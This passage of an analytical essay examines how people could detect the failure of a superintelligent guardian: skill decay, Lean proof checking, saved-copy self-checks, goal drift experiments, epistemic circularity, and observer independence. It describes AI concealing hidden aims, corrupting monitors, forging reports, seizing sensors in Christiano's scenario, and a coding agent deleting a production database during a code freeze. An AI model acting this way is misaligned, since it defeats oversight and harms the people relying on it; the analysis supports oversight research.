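Much of what a guardian does would come without proof, and checking it would take trained people. If Goertzel's Nanny took seriously its mandate to listen to thoughtful critics, it would have a reason to make sure such critics existed and were well informed. It might also value human competence for its own sake, as a good parent values a child's.

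A guardian superintelligence would be well equipped to teach. It could give every student a private tutor, stage realistic accidents, and plant errors in routine work, then tell trainees how many they had missed. In Gan and Gan's model, the cost of training leads the organization to let skill fade. A guardian that had abolished scarcity could make that cost almost trivial, apart from the students' time.

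The guardian's motive for preserving people's skills depends on how it fails, and the motive disappears in the failures that people would most need to detect. If its aims are sound and it has misjudged one drug, it still has good reason to train pharmacologists who might catch the mistake, though it may teach them the same mistaken pharmacology. If its aims have drifted, its idea of what people need to know has probably drifted too. If it has hidden aims that conflict with human survival, it has no reason to maintain the skills that could expose it, and it could keep schools open for appearances while leaving out what inspectors need to learn.

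However, skills can outlast the motive for teaching them. Gan and Gan assume, for illustration, that people lose 15% of their skill each period. At that rate, 44% remains after five periods without training and 20% after ten. Someone who qualified under a sound guardian might keep practicing for decades after it went wrong, and could train a few successors. A sudden end to the training would also be a warning, although people might not notice a slow decline in its quality.

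This is a good argument about a guardian that starts well and later deteriorates or comes under someone's control. It doesn't apply to a guardian that had bad aims from the beginning, unless people acquired their skills before it took over. Either way, people would do better not to rely on the guardian's goodwill. They could adopt a practice floor, a rule requiring a minimum amount of unassisted work to stay qualified, and enforce it themselves from the start.

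### Skills people want to keep

Enforcement might be less necessary if people enjoyed the work. People still play games that machines easily beat them at, and Go players now study opening sequences that the program AlphaGo Zero invented, as one of its developers recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

Mathematicians have had less time to adjust, but some have reacted in the same spirit. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the same continuous shape as the four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly. One of the model's two arguments used tools that Kim Morrison had helped develop, and it had no formal proof yet. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted and immediately set up a project to write one. Morrison invited readers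 to use their own AIs to fill in the missing steps, and asked mathematicians who knew the subject to correct and improve the plan.

A few hundred enthusiasts in each field might be enough to detect a guardian's failure, if they could read the evidence and everyone else were prepared to listen to them. Krook's worry about people in general losing their judgment would then matter less for detection. But people choose their hobbies for pleasure, and the skills that a guardian's inspectors need may offer little of it. Auditing a pathogen laboratory's inventory has none of the tournaments, fans or long history that Go has, and an amateur would have trouble getting into the laboratory. Morrison's reaction also came within a day or so of the result, so it can't show whether anyone will still care in fifty years.

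### What the checker must control

Even a perfect check covers only the claim as written. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. For example, a guardian could prove that a laboratory will never release a pathogen if the definition of "release" covered only leaks through the ventilation.

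Reading the statement can be a large job. According to Xena, a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that all the code did so, but a casual reader could easily have assumed it did. The disproof of the Poincaré conjecture also needs careful reading. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the formal proof establishes only one counterexample, while the accompanying papers also assert that there are infinitely many.

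Many of the claims that matter most under a guardian have no precise statement. People could ask for a proof that a program never opens a certain valve above a certain pressure, but not for a proof that the guardian still interprets "dangerous technology" as its founders did, because nobody has defined that in a form that a kernel could check. Similarly, Freivalds' test can confirm that a harvest forecast follows from the figures in A and B, but not that anyone harvested the grain.

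The checker also needs a computer that the guardian does not control. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until he could see the code compile, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with it, but a dishonest owner of such a machine could make it report success whatever the code contained. Even on a trusted machine, a checker that has been proved sound can fail because of bugs in the software that translates and runs it, as de Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. His team addresses this by running a second version built with different tools. If the guardian had designed every processor and compiler for a century, people might have no tools that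 it had not designed. They could run Freivalds' test on a small matrix by hand, but they could not check 62 gigabytes of proof that way.

Freivalds' test in turn depends on random numbers that the guardian cannot predict. If the guardian knew that the checker in the earlier example would choose r = (1, 0), it could put any error in the second column of C without being caught. Running twenty rounds would not help if it knew all twenty lists in advance, because for matrices with more than twenty columns it can always construct an error that they all miss. The checker therefore has to choose the lists after receiving C, using a source that the guardian cannot influence or predict. Coin tosses would work, but twenty rounds on a matrix with 10,000 columns take 200,000 tosses, or about 56 hours at one toss a second. Most people would rather generate the numbers on a computer, which would have to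 be one that the guardian had not built.

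## The view that the guardian could check itself

A person with a trusted computer and a source of random numbers could verify some of a guardian's claims, but the guardian might check itself far better, since it could examine its own workings directly and would never get bored. If it reliably noticed when its aims had changed or its judgment had worsened, people's ability to notice would matter less.

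*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) provides the most detailed support for this view. It concludes that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could pursue the same goals for millions of years. This would be technologically feasible if the institution had no rival of comparable power. Such an institution closely resembles a guardian, and most of the methods that would keep its goals stable work by detecting changes in them.

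Finnveden and colleagues make a claim about what is feasible and say little about whether it is likely or desirable. They do not argue that the long-term future must depend on early choices, because few people might want an institution that they couldn't later change. Nor do they argue that stability would take much deliberate effort, since it might come about by default. They also leave open whether anyone will learn how to align AI before AGI arrives. They do not set out to assess whether human observers would be useful, so concluding from their work that people needn't watch requires a further argument.

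### Storing a mind without errors

A computer stores a goal, or an entire artificial mind, as a long string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. Faulty hardware occasionally flips one. Digital error correction stores extra information that lets the computer find and repair the damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit and use the value that most of the copies share.

Suppose there are three copies, and each independently has a 1% chance of flipping in a given year. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them flip:

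3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The two extra copies make an error more than thirty times less likely. With five copies the chance is about 1 in 100,000, and with seven it is about 1 in 3 million. The computer also has to repair flipped copies regularly, or the damage builds up. Even with yearly repairs, three copies leave a 26% chance that the majority is wrong at some point in a thousand years, but seven copies reduce this to about 0.03%.

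Real hardware is much more reliable than this, and engineers have codes that need less extra storage. Voting also protects calculations. Several machines do each part, and the most common answer goes on to the next part. The total work grows only slightly faster than the size of the calculation.

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hit a computer would damage all its bits at once. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore keep copies in many places around the world. They add that such damage tends to be noticeable, because it usually makes a system malfunction immediately and rarely produces a hidden change that matters only years later.

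### Consulting the original mind

Perfect storage would not keep a working guardian's aims fixed, because the guardian has to learn. Error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but a correctly running program can still arrive at new values. A guardian's understanding of a term like "dangerous technology" can also shift while the wording of its goal stays the same.

The proposed remedy is to save the original mind and start a fresh copy of it whenever a decision is unfamiliar or especially important. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes an earlier version of the idea for software copies of human brains. An organization would test a saved mind thoroughly for loyalty, put copies of it to work, and replace each copy with a fresh one after a short time, before experience could change its values.

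Suppose that in its 150th year a guardian wants to stop schools from teaching chemistry. It runs the copy of itself that it saved in its first year, explains the situation, and asks whether this is what its founders meant by blocking dangerous technology. People living at the time might find the ban a small step, but the saved copy would compare it with the original mandate and see how far 150 years of small steps had moved from it, which no living person could do from memory.

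But the saved mind knows nothing about the previous 150 years. If students can now make a deadly pathogen with school equipment, the ban might be a correct application of the old goal to a new world. If the saved mind approves the ban after a long briefing, it can be hard to tell whether it learned something relevant or the briefing changed its values. *BeliefShift* (2026), which concerns the opinions of people who talk to AI models, notes that a change of mind caused by evidence looks much like one caused by a model's repeated nudging.

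Finnveden and colleagues suggest some ways to tell them apart. A less-informed copy could hear a faithful summary of the informed copy's reasoning and judge whether it breaks a rule that the original never wanted broken. The institution could also give many copies the same arguments separately, in different orders. If the verdict depends on the order, something other than the goal is influencing it. If the copies cannot agree, the institution could choose an option that is less than ideal but clearly not catastrophic. A very cautious institution could avoid such dilemmas by halting progress in philosophy, or even in technology.

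There is some evidence that briefings can lead a sound copy astray. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had AI models run a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximize profit, while other messages pressed them to favor companies with low emissions. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to their goal for 30 steps. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini and could see its record, several continued its drift. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the experimenters rewrote its instructions to favor low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant to drift across the experiments.

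These were models from 2025, and their goal came from written instructions. Such a goal may be easier to dislodge than one acquired in training. A guardian could also give the saved mind a summary instead of the full record. But a guardian that has drifted may slant the summary, and the saved mind would have no other source.

### Testing for loyalty

The institution would also test the AI systems that do its everyday work. Testers could run a copy of a system through simulated crises and check its internal computations for warning signs, such as an attempt to work out whether it is being tested. Developers have begun to automate simpler comparisons. *SAHOO* (2026) describes an index that tracks goal drift in self-improving systems by measuring changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution of their outputs.

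Finnveden and colleagues want the testers to be at least as competent as the system they are testing. Otherwise the system might spot a flaw in the test that the testers missed, or choose a harmful action that they didn't recognize as harmful. This is probably the best argument for letting a guardian check itself, because copies of the guardian, unlike people, would be competent enough.

Even competent testers cannot try everything. For example, a system might behave well until it sees the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. It could recognize them by multiplying them, but the testers could not find them to run the test. Simulating a century of experience might also take too much computation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system closely whenever it receives a kind of input that nobody could test, and relying on tools that read its internal computations. They think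 it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift, but admit they have no arguments that "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift".

### Mistakes in the original

All these methods compare a later mind with an earlier one. If the original contained a mistake, every copy preserves it. If there is a 5% chance that the founders gave the guardian a badly chosen goal, the chance that most copies of that goal are wrong is at least 5%, however many copies the guardian keeps. Shulman pointed out that an organization staffed by identical saved minds could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". In either case, comparing the staff with the saved mind would reveal nothing wrong.

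Self-checking could make the founders' mistakes harder to correct. If the guardian learned enough to recognize one, the saved mind might treat this improvement as drift and overrule it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could suppress changes that come from reflection and learning, though many institutions would want to allow such changes.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) provides a small-scale example. Its experiments gave AI models personas based on real people's answers to the World Values Survey and had them talk to one another. Few personas moved away from the values they expressed in their first two conversations. With GPT-4o, the most stable model, only 1.9% did so by the stricter measure. But the final mix of values across the whole simulated society differed systematically from the survey's. Checking each persona against its own early behavior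 would have missed this, because a distortion already present in that behavior would not show up as a change.

A goal that was right at the start can also stop fitting as the world changes. Founders who told a guardian to protect "humans" might never have considered whether that included people who had uploaded themselves to computers. The saved mind could answer that question, but it would be making a new decision on the founders' behalf.

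Additional copies also can't supply information that none of them has. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, consider two situations that leave identical internal records, although the system has drifted from its goal in only one. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one, and more monitors reading the same record don't help. Similarly, nobody can tell whether a plausible reference in a paper's bibliography is real without looking it up. A guardian could check outside the record itself, so the result doesn't prove that the checker has to be human. But a guardian that certified its own honesty would be asking people to take its word.

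### Whether goals can be separated from thinking

Self-checking would be much easier if a guardian kept its goals in a separate file. It could learn anything without affecting the file, and comparing the file with the original would reveal any change. Finnveden and colleagues don't rely on this, because humans are their only example of general intelligence, and human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If a guardian's values were like this, a checker could only compare how the old and new minds judged particular cases, and agreement on those cases would not guarantee agreement on others.

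The economist Robin Hanson is more skeptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he doubts that AGI will have the "value modularity" that would keep its values stable. He points out that computer software is already immortal in the relevant sense, yet its values often change and it "consistently rots". This argument applies better to working systems than to archives, because people keep rewriting software that is in use, while a file in storage stays as it was. But a guardian would have to maintain a machine that could still run its original mind, and that mind might be of little use in a world it was not designed for.

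*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether a superintelligence would have one overriding goal. On this account, an intelligent agent needs many values and has to balance them flexibly in an unpredictable world. A guardian might then give more weight to safety during an epidemic and more to freedom afterwards. A checker would have to decide whether each shift was normal adaptation or the start of drift, and a saved mind with equally flexible values might not settle that question.

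A guardian also might not want to preserve its goals. Many writers assume it would, because an AI that loses a goal is less likely to achieve it. The philosophy paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has abandoned a goal is no longer failing to do what its goals require. If this is right, designers would have to build in the motive for self-checking and could not expect it to follow from intelligence alone.

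### Whether human observers would add anything

Even if a guardian's self-checks were imperfect, people might not improve on them. A superintelligence's subtle mistakes could be far beyond human understanding, and if it wanted to deceive people, it could make its failures look like successes. Suppose that people's ability to tell such failures from sound cases, measured by d′, is 0.1. If they accept false alarms in 5% of sound cases, they will catch about 6% of the failures, barely more than by flagging cases at random. Even if generations of practice doubled their d′, they would catch only about 7%.

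People can also make a good system worse. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which humans and AI together did better than humans alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two alone. People sometimes miss an AI's errors and sometimes replace its correct answers with wrong ones. This is a reason not to let people routinely override a guardian, but a weaker reason not to have them watch it, because an observer who only raises an alarm does not change the guardian's decisions.

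However, some failures are crude, and people can see the results without understanding the cause. In 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, and people could tell that the data was gone without following the agent's reasoning. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes like this, but a badly chosen goal can have crude results even when a guardian pursues it competently. If a guardian confined everyone to their homes to prevent accidents, its saved copies might all approve, but people would need no expertise to see that something had gone wrong.

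Crude failures, though, give people little reason to preserve expert skill, because with a d′ of 4 people would already catch 99% of them at the same false-alarm rate. Skill is most valuable for failures between the extremes, where doubling a d′ of 1 would raise the share people catch from 26% to 64%. A Deloitte report that the Australian government published contained a modern error of this kind, a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. The quotation looked genuine, and the error came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. Anyone could have confirmed the mistake by reading the judgment, but first somebody had to suspect the quotation and know where to look.

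## The view that warning signs need observers the guardian did not make

A reader could expose the fabricated quotation in the Deloitte report because the court, not Deloitte, had published the judgment. Under a guardian, the same system might write the report, keep the court's records and run the website that displays them. Skill would then help little, because nothing a skilled reader checked would change if the guardian failed. On this view, people can detect a failure only if some observers or instruments are outside the guardian's control.

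### How the evidence could disappear

Paul Christiano's 2021 story about reassuring measurements describes how people could lose such evidence through a series of sensible steps. AI systems start to run factories, warehouses and construction, and at first people understand what the systems are doing. As the systems improve, people can no longer evaluate a factory design or an investment argument, so they judge by results. Shareholders get their money, customers like the products, and cities stay safe in war games.

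Some of the results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city because corrupted communications make the city look safe.

People respond by penalizing any AI whose success later turns out to be fraudulent. They also audit the auditors and add satellites and cameras, so that corrupting one link in the monitoring is no longer enough to fool them. These repairs work, but they train the AIs to avoid anything people would later see as trouble, which is slightly different from avoiding trouble itself.

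Machines begin to build the sensors, the communications network and the systems that hold other machines to account. People can find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another AI. Human watchdogs could once explain why a danger was real, and people acted on their warnings, but eventually nobody can tell a real danger from an invented one. Some AI auditors report no problem. Others, trained to be more skeptical, always report one but cannot demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Finally, machines seize the sensors and data centers, stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and replace the incoming data with permanent good news, and no report records any of this.

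These AIs pursue good reports, and eventually the surest way to get them is to control whatever produces the reports. They did not begin with a secret plan to do this.

Christiano did not think this was the most likely future. In his story, aligning AI is harder, society handles it more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He guessed that the story lay around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. In reply to readers, he said he expected people to have more time to solve these problems and to make much more progress.

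Christiano's story also has many competing AIs and no guardian. One reader asked why no inspector AI would earn a reward by exposing the plan. Christiano answered that people would train AIs to explain risks to them, so the story needs a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. Under a guardian, there might be no rival AI to point out the catches. But competition also prevents the people in the story from slowing down. Without that pressure, a society under a guardian could more easily keep some crude sensors that people had built themselves.

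### Checking a gauge against itself

By the end of the story, people are checking AI reports against other AI reports. Philosophers have studied this mistake in a simpler form. In an example that Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000, Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and then reasons that the gauge was right because its reading matched the tank. After ten days she has counted ten readings as correct and none as wrong, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she would have reached the same count with a broken gauge.

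William Alston called this epistemic circularity, which means defending a source's reliability with premises that come from that source. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston thought people could not avoid it altogether, because nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them. He accepted that a circular argument can justify its conclusion if the source really is reliable. But he noted that crystal-ball gazing, if it were reliable, could also be shown to be reliable by its own record. Such an argument therefore doesn't help anyone distinguish good sources from bad ones, which people under a guardian would need to do.

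Stewart Cohen argued that knowledge becomes too easy if a source can provide it before anyone knows that the source is reliable. But verifying every source first would never end, because each check relies on another source that also needs verifying. People who appointed an inspector to check the guardian would have to check the inspector, and then check whoever checked the inspector. Since they have to stop somewhere, it makes sense to stop at a source that the guardian's failure would not affect.

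A circular argument also cannot remove a doubt somebody already has. Suppose a doctor sees several unexplained deaths and begins to doubt the guardian's medical records. If the guardian replies that its records show no unusual deaths, the doctor has no reason to be reassured, because the reply relies on the records the doctor doubts.

Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, argues that using a source's own outputs to show that it is reliable is always illegitimate, because the same argument could be made for many unreliable sources. He has no objection to a track record that somebody has checked by other means. He points out that a real driver checks a fuel gauge without thinking, since the needle falls during a journey and rises after a stop for fuel. Similarly, farmers could compare a guardian's harvest forecast with the grain they bring in.

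### Barnett's reply

David James Barnett (2013) argues in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* that philosophers have misidentified Roxanne's mistake, and that nothing is especially wrong with using a questionable source to assess itself. If Roxanne is entitled to believe the gauge on each of the ten days, it is hard to see why she should not conclude that it is reliable. A gauge that picked one of the five possible readings at random would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million. Her mistake must therefore come earlier, when she believes the first reading without any reason to trust the gauge.

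If Barnett is right, people who had good reasons to trust a guardian, such as the results of tests they ran before it took power, could give some weight to its reports about itself. Without such reasons, they would have no grounds for believing either those reports or its harvest forecasts.

Barnett works out how much a self-assessment is worth on an imaginary island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor meets an islander who is equally likely to be either. If the islander says that somebody else is a knight, and that person is also equally likely to be either, the visitor should be 75% confident that it is true. If the islander claims to be a knight, the figure is only 67%. A knight would certainly make this claim and a fool would make it half the time:

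0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 67%

Self-praise is weaker evidence because a fool who is wrong about himself always errs in his own favor, while his mistakes about other people can favor them or count against them. For the same reason, a confession is stronger evidence. A knight would never claim to be a fool, so an islander who does must be one.

The result is worse if the island also has knaves, who always answer incorrectly. Suppose an islander is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave, and claims to be a knight. A knave would also say this. The chance that the islander is a knight rises from 33% to 40%, but the chance that the islander is a knave rises by the same amount, so the next answer is still no more likely to be right than wrong.

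Barnett assumes in these examples that a source is as reliable about itself as it is about other matters. That assumption would fail for a guardian with hidden aims, which could be right about harvests, epidemics and earthquakes for centuries and lie only about its aims. Its record on everything else, even if people had checked it independently, would then be weak evidence about the statement they most needed to evaluate. Barnett may be right that circularity is not the underlying fault, but people would still have a special reason to distrust a guardian's account of itself, because a deceptive guardian would have a motive to falsify it.

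### What a report of "all well" is worth

The value of a report depends on how much more probable it is when the guardian is sound than when it has failed:

likelihood ratio = P(report, if the guardian is sound) ÷ P(report, if it has failed)

Multiplying the odds that the guardian is sound by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose someone is 90% confident that the guardian is sound, which is odds of 9 to 1. An inspector would raise an alarm 50% of the time if the guardian had failed and 5% of the time if it were sound. A report that all is well therefore has a probability of 95% if the guardian is sound and 50% if it has failed, so it multiplies the odds by 1.9. The odds rise to about 17 to 1, and confidence rises to 94.5%. If the inspector raises an alarm instead, the odds are multiplied by 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1, and confidence falls to 47%.

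Now suppose the guardian itself reports that all is well, and would do so whether or not it had failed. The ratio is 1 ÷ 1, so confidence stays at 90% however often the guardian repeats the report. Both kinds of auditor in Christiano's story are equally uninformative, because one always reassures people and the other always warns them. Each has a sensitivity index (d′) of 0.

The ratio also depends on what kind of failure people have in mind. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the guardian has failed. In half of these cases it has made an honest mistake that it would notice and report, and in the other half it is deceiving people. A report of "all well" rules out the honest mistakes and reduces the total chance of failure to 5.3%, so it is useful. But all of the remaining risk comes from deception, which has become slightly more likely, up from 5%.

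Adding more observers may not help. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose the guru says that something is true and a follower agrees. The likelihood ratio for the two opinions together is the guru's own ratio multiplied by

P(follower agrees, if the guru is right) ÷ P(follower agrees, if the guru is wrong)

If a guru's followers are as likely to agree with him when he is wrong as when he is right, their agreement is no evidence that he is right, whether there is one follower or a thousand. This holds even if they agree with him only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases. People therefore could not establish that a guardian's auditors were independent by counting how often they disagreed with it. The guardian could have them object to one decision in five at random, and their approval of the other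 four would still be no evidence that those decisions were right.

### Supplied, educated, informed or permitted

A guardian can influence an observer's report by supplying or educating the observer, providing the information the observer uses, or merely permitting the observer to work. Each kind of dependence leaves people able to detect some failures but not others.

A guardian has most control over the observers it supplies, such as an AI auditor or a network of sensors, and could design them to miss a failure it wanted to hide. Developers have already faced a mild version of this problem. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an analysis of the safety document that Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 4.6, notes that the company, under time pressure, used the model to debug the software that evaluated it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could "influence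 the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". The analysis does not claim that the model did so.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the danger from misaligned models. A review like this is useful, whoever wrote it, if it identifies a weakness that people can confirm for themselves. Its praise is much less useful, because a misaligned model would also have reason to praise a reassuring assessment.

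People educated by the guardian may have their own instruments and no wish to please it, but they interpret what they see using what it taught them. If it wrongly taught doctors that a certain rash was harmless, they could examine the rash carefully and honestly and still send the patient home. Education would do less to hide a crude failure, since it would be very hard to keep people from noticing that half their neighbors had died.

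Observers who depend on the guardian for information have the opposite problem, since they may be well trained but see only what it gives them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, were in a similar position when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Such reviewers can find gaps in an argument or figures that don't add up, as accountants sometimes can in falsified accounts. But they cannot discover an incident that the report leaves out without a trace, and a superintelligence could presumably write a report with no inconsistencies.

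Finally, some observers collect and interpret their own evidence, but only because the guardian allows it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic redacted more heavily a few weeks later, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

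The right to disclose redactions is valuable because censorship does the most harm when nobody can see it. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a failing guardian replaces four out of five of the inspector's alarms with a forged "all well". People would then receive that message 90% of the time after a failure, compared with 95% if the guardian were sound. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.06, so the message raises their confidence that the guardian is sound from 90% to only 90.5%.

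If the guardian could block reports but not forge them, inspectors could publish on a fixed date and the public could treat a missing report as an alarm. This rule would be harder to follow if a sound guardian also had good reasons to withhold reports, such as keeping the recipe for a pathogen secret, because people would have to decide how much secrecy was normal. METR also works in a world with other AI companies, courts and newspapers, where an evaluator who objected to a redaction could resign and say so. A guardian's inspectors might have nowhere else to publish.

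### Whether anyone would be independent

An obvious objection is that nobody under a guardian would be free of its influence. After two hundred years, everyone would have learned to read in its schools, eaten food from its farms and studied history from its archives. If detecting the guardian's failure required observers it had never influenced, detection would be impossible.

But observers only need to be independent of the guardian on the particular failure they are reporting. A farmer who had learned everything from the guardian could still see that a field was bare, and would report something different if the crop had grown. The same farmer's opinion on whether the guardian had misinterpreted "dangerous technology" might be worthless if it came entirely from a school lesson.

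Goldman likewise requires only partial independence. Observers can reach a conclusion without relying on the original source, as when two people witness the same event or run separate experiments. They can also start from the source's reasoning, look for objections the source never considered, and agree only if those objections fail. By this standard, a student of the guardian could still be a useful critic. Frequent agreement with the guardian would not prove that the student lacked independence, since two accurate thermometers give the same reading when they measure the same temperature.

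Goldman also considers an extreme theory of science, on which scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with one another and never reflect nature. If that were true, agreement among any number of scientists would add no evidence. The objection about universal influence depends on a similarly extreme assumption, that because of the guardian's control, nothing else people encounter affects what they believe. A guardian might achieve this for obscure matters, but it would have more trouble with things people experience directly, such as hunger.

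Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes the same idea measurable for software that AI writes, protects and tests. He treats independence as a property of a pair, such as a builder and a tester, with respect to a class of faults. The chance that a fault gets past both is

P(escape) = average fault rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the tester tends to miss faults in the same cases where the builder tends to make them.

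Suppose one drug in ten is of an unfamiliar type. A guardian misjudges half of the unfamiliar drugs and none of the others, so its average error rate is 5%. Its human inspectors would miss 80% of errors about unfamiliar drugs and none about the others, so their average miss rate across all drugs is 8%. If the guardian's errors and the inspectors' misses were independent, there would be undetected errors about 0.4% of drugs. The actual figure is 4%, ten times higher, because the inspectors fail on the same type of drug as the guardian.

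This could happen because unfamiliar drugs are difficult for everyone, or because the inspectors learned pharmacology from the guardian. Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by comparing how often a checker misses the builder's faults with how often it misses faults from elsewhere. In this example, inspectors miss 80% of the guardian's errors but 8% of errors that somebody else has planted evenly among all the drugs, which again gives a ratio of ten. Calculating the ratio requires knowing what the guardian's errors were, so people could do it for mistakes that came to light later, but not for a deception that nobody had uncovered.

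Formal separation doesn't guarantee independence of this kind. Ghanem cites an engineering standard, IEEE 1012, which requires an independent verifier to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two organizations can meet all three conditions and still share blind spots if they use the same AI model. People also lose some independence when they read the machine's assessment before forming their own. People inspecting a guardian could easily avoid this by writing down their judgment first.

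The observers also do not have to be human. Ghanem argues that different AI models, conventional software tools and formal proofs can restore independence for the faults they cover. Under a guardian, such observers could include a river gauge that people built before the guardian took power, provided they could still repair the gauge themselves.

Independence alone, however, does not make an observer useful. Somebody who knows nothing about viruses and guesses whether a laboratory is safe is independent of the guardian, but the guess has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no more informative than a forged report. Observers that depend on the guardian can also be useful. A thermometer that the guardian made would probably still register a fever after the guardian had misjudged a drug. The claim that only independent observers are useful is therefore too strong if "independent" means not made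 by the guardian. The claim is most convincing for deliberate concealment, because a guardian trying to hide a failure could corrupt anything it controlled.

People would also need to know which observers were independent. A guardian that wanted to appear accountable could create its own dissidents, who would criticize it on minor matters such as train timetables but not on serious ones such as weapons. Telling them apart from real critics might take expertise that the public lacked. The safest evidence would be what people could see for themselves. Goldman points out that somebody with no training cannot check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130 beforehand, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. People could test many of a guardian's predictions this way without asking it anything. These tests would show how accurate its forecasts were but not what its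 aims were, because a guardian that was hiding its aims would also predict the eclipse correctly.

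## Whether relying on a better system weakens the skill of checking it

Even an observer who is independent of the guardian must be able to recognize its failure. Nobody can yet test people who live under a guardian, but researchers have measured how well doctors, pilots, students and Go players perform on their own after working or training with a machine. Some did worse, some did about as well as before, and professional Go players improved.

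### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can watch the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. The software ran only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

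The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

These rates are not the share of adenomas that the doctors caught, because nobody knows how many they missed. Each one combines two quantities:

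share of examinations with a find = share of patients who have adenomas × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

If 40% of patients had adenomas throughout the study, the doctors went from detecting them in 71% of those patients to 56%. But if the share with adenomas fell to 31.5% among the later patients, the doctors were still detecting them in 71% of those who had them. The study measured only the share of all patients in whom doctors found adenomas, so it can't distinguish these cases.

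The mix of patients may well have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, doing 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI. In the examinations without AI, the median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose, which would raise it. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences, and the records gave no reason for 37% of the examinations. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Detection also fell most at the two centers that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

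The examinations with AI provide another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, less than the 28.4% they had found earlier without AI, although randomized trials have found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, but the difference was also small enough to be chance.

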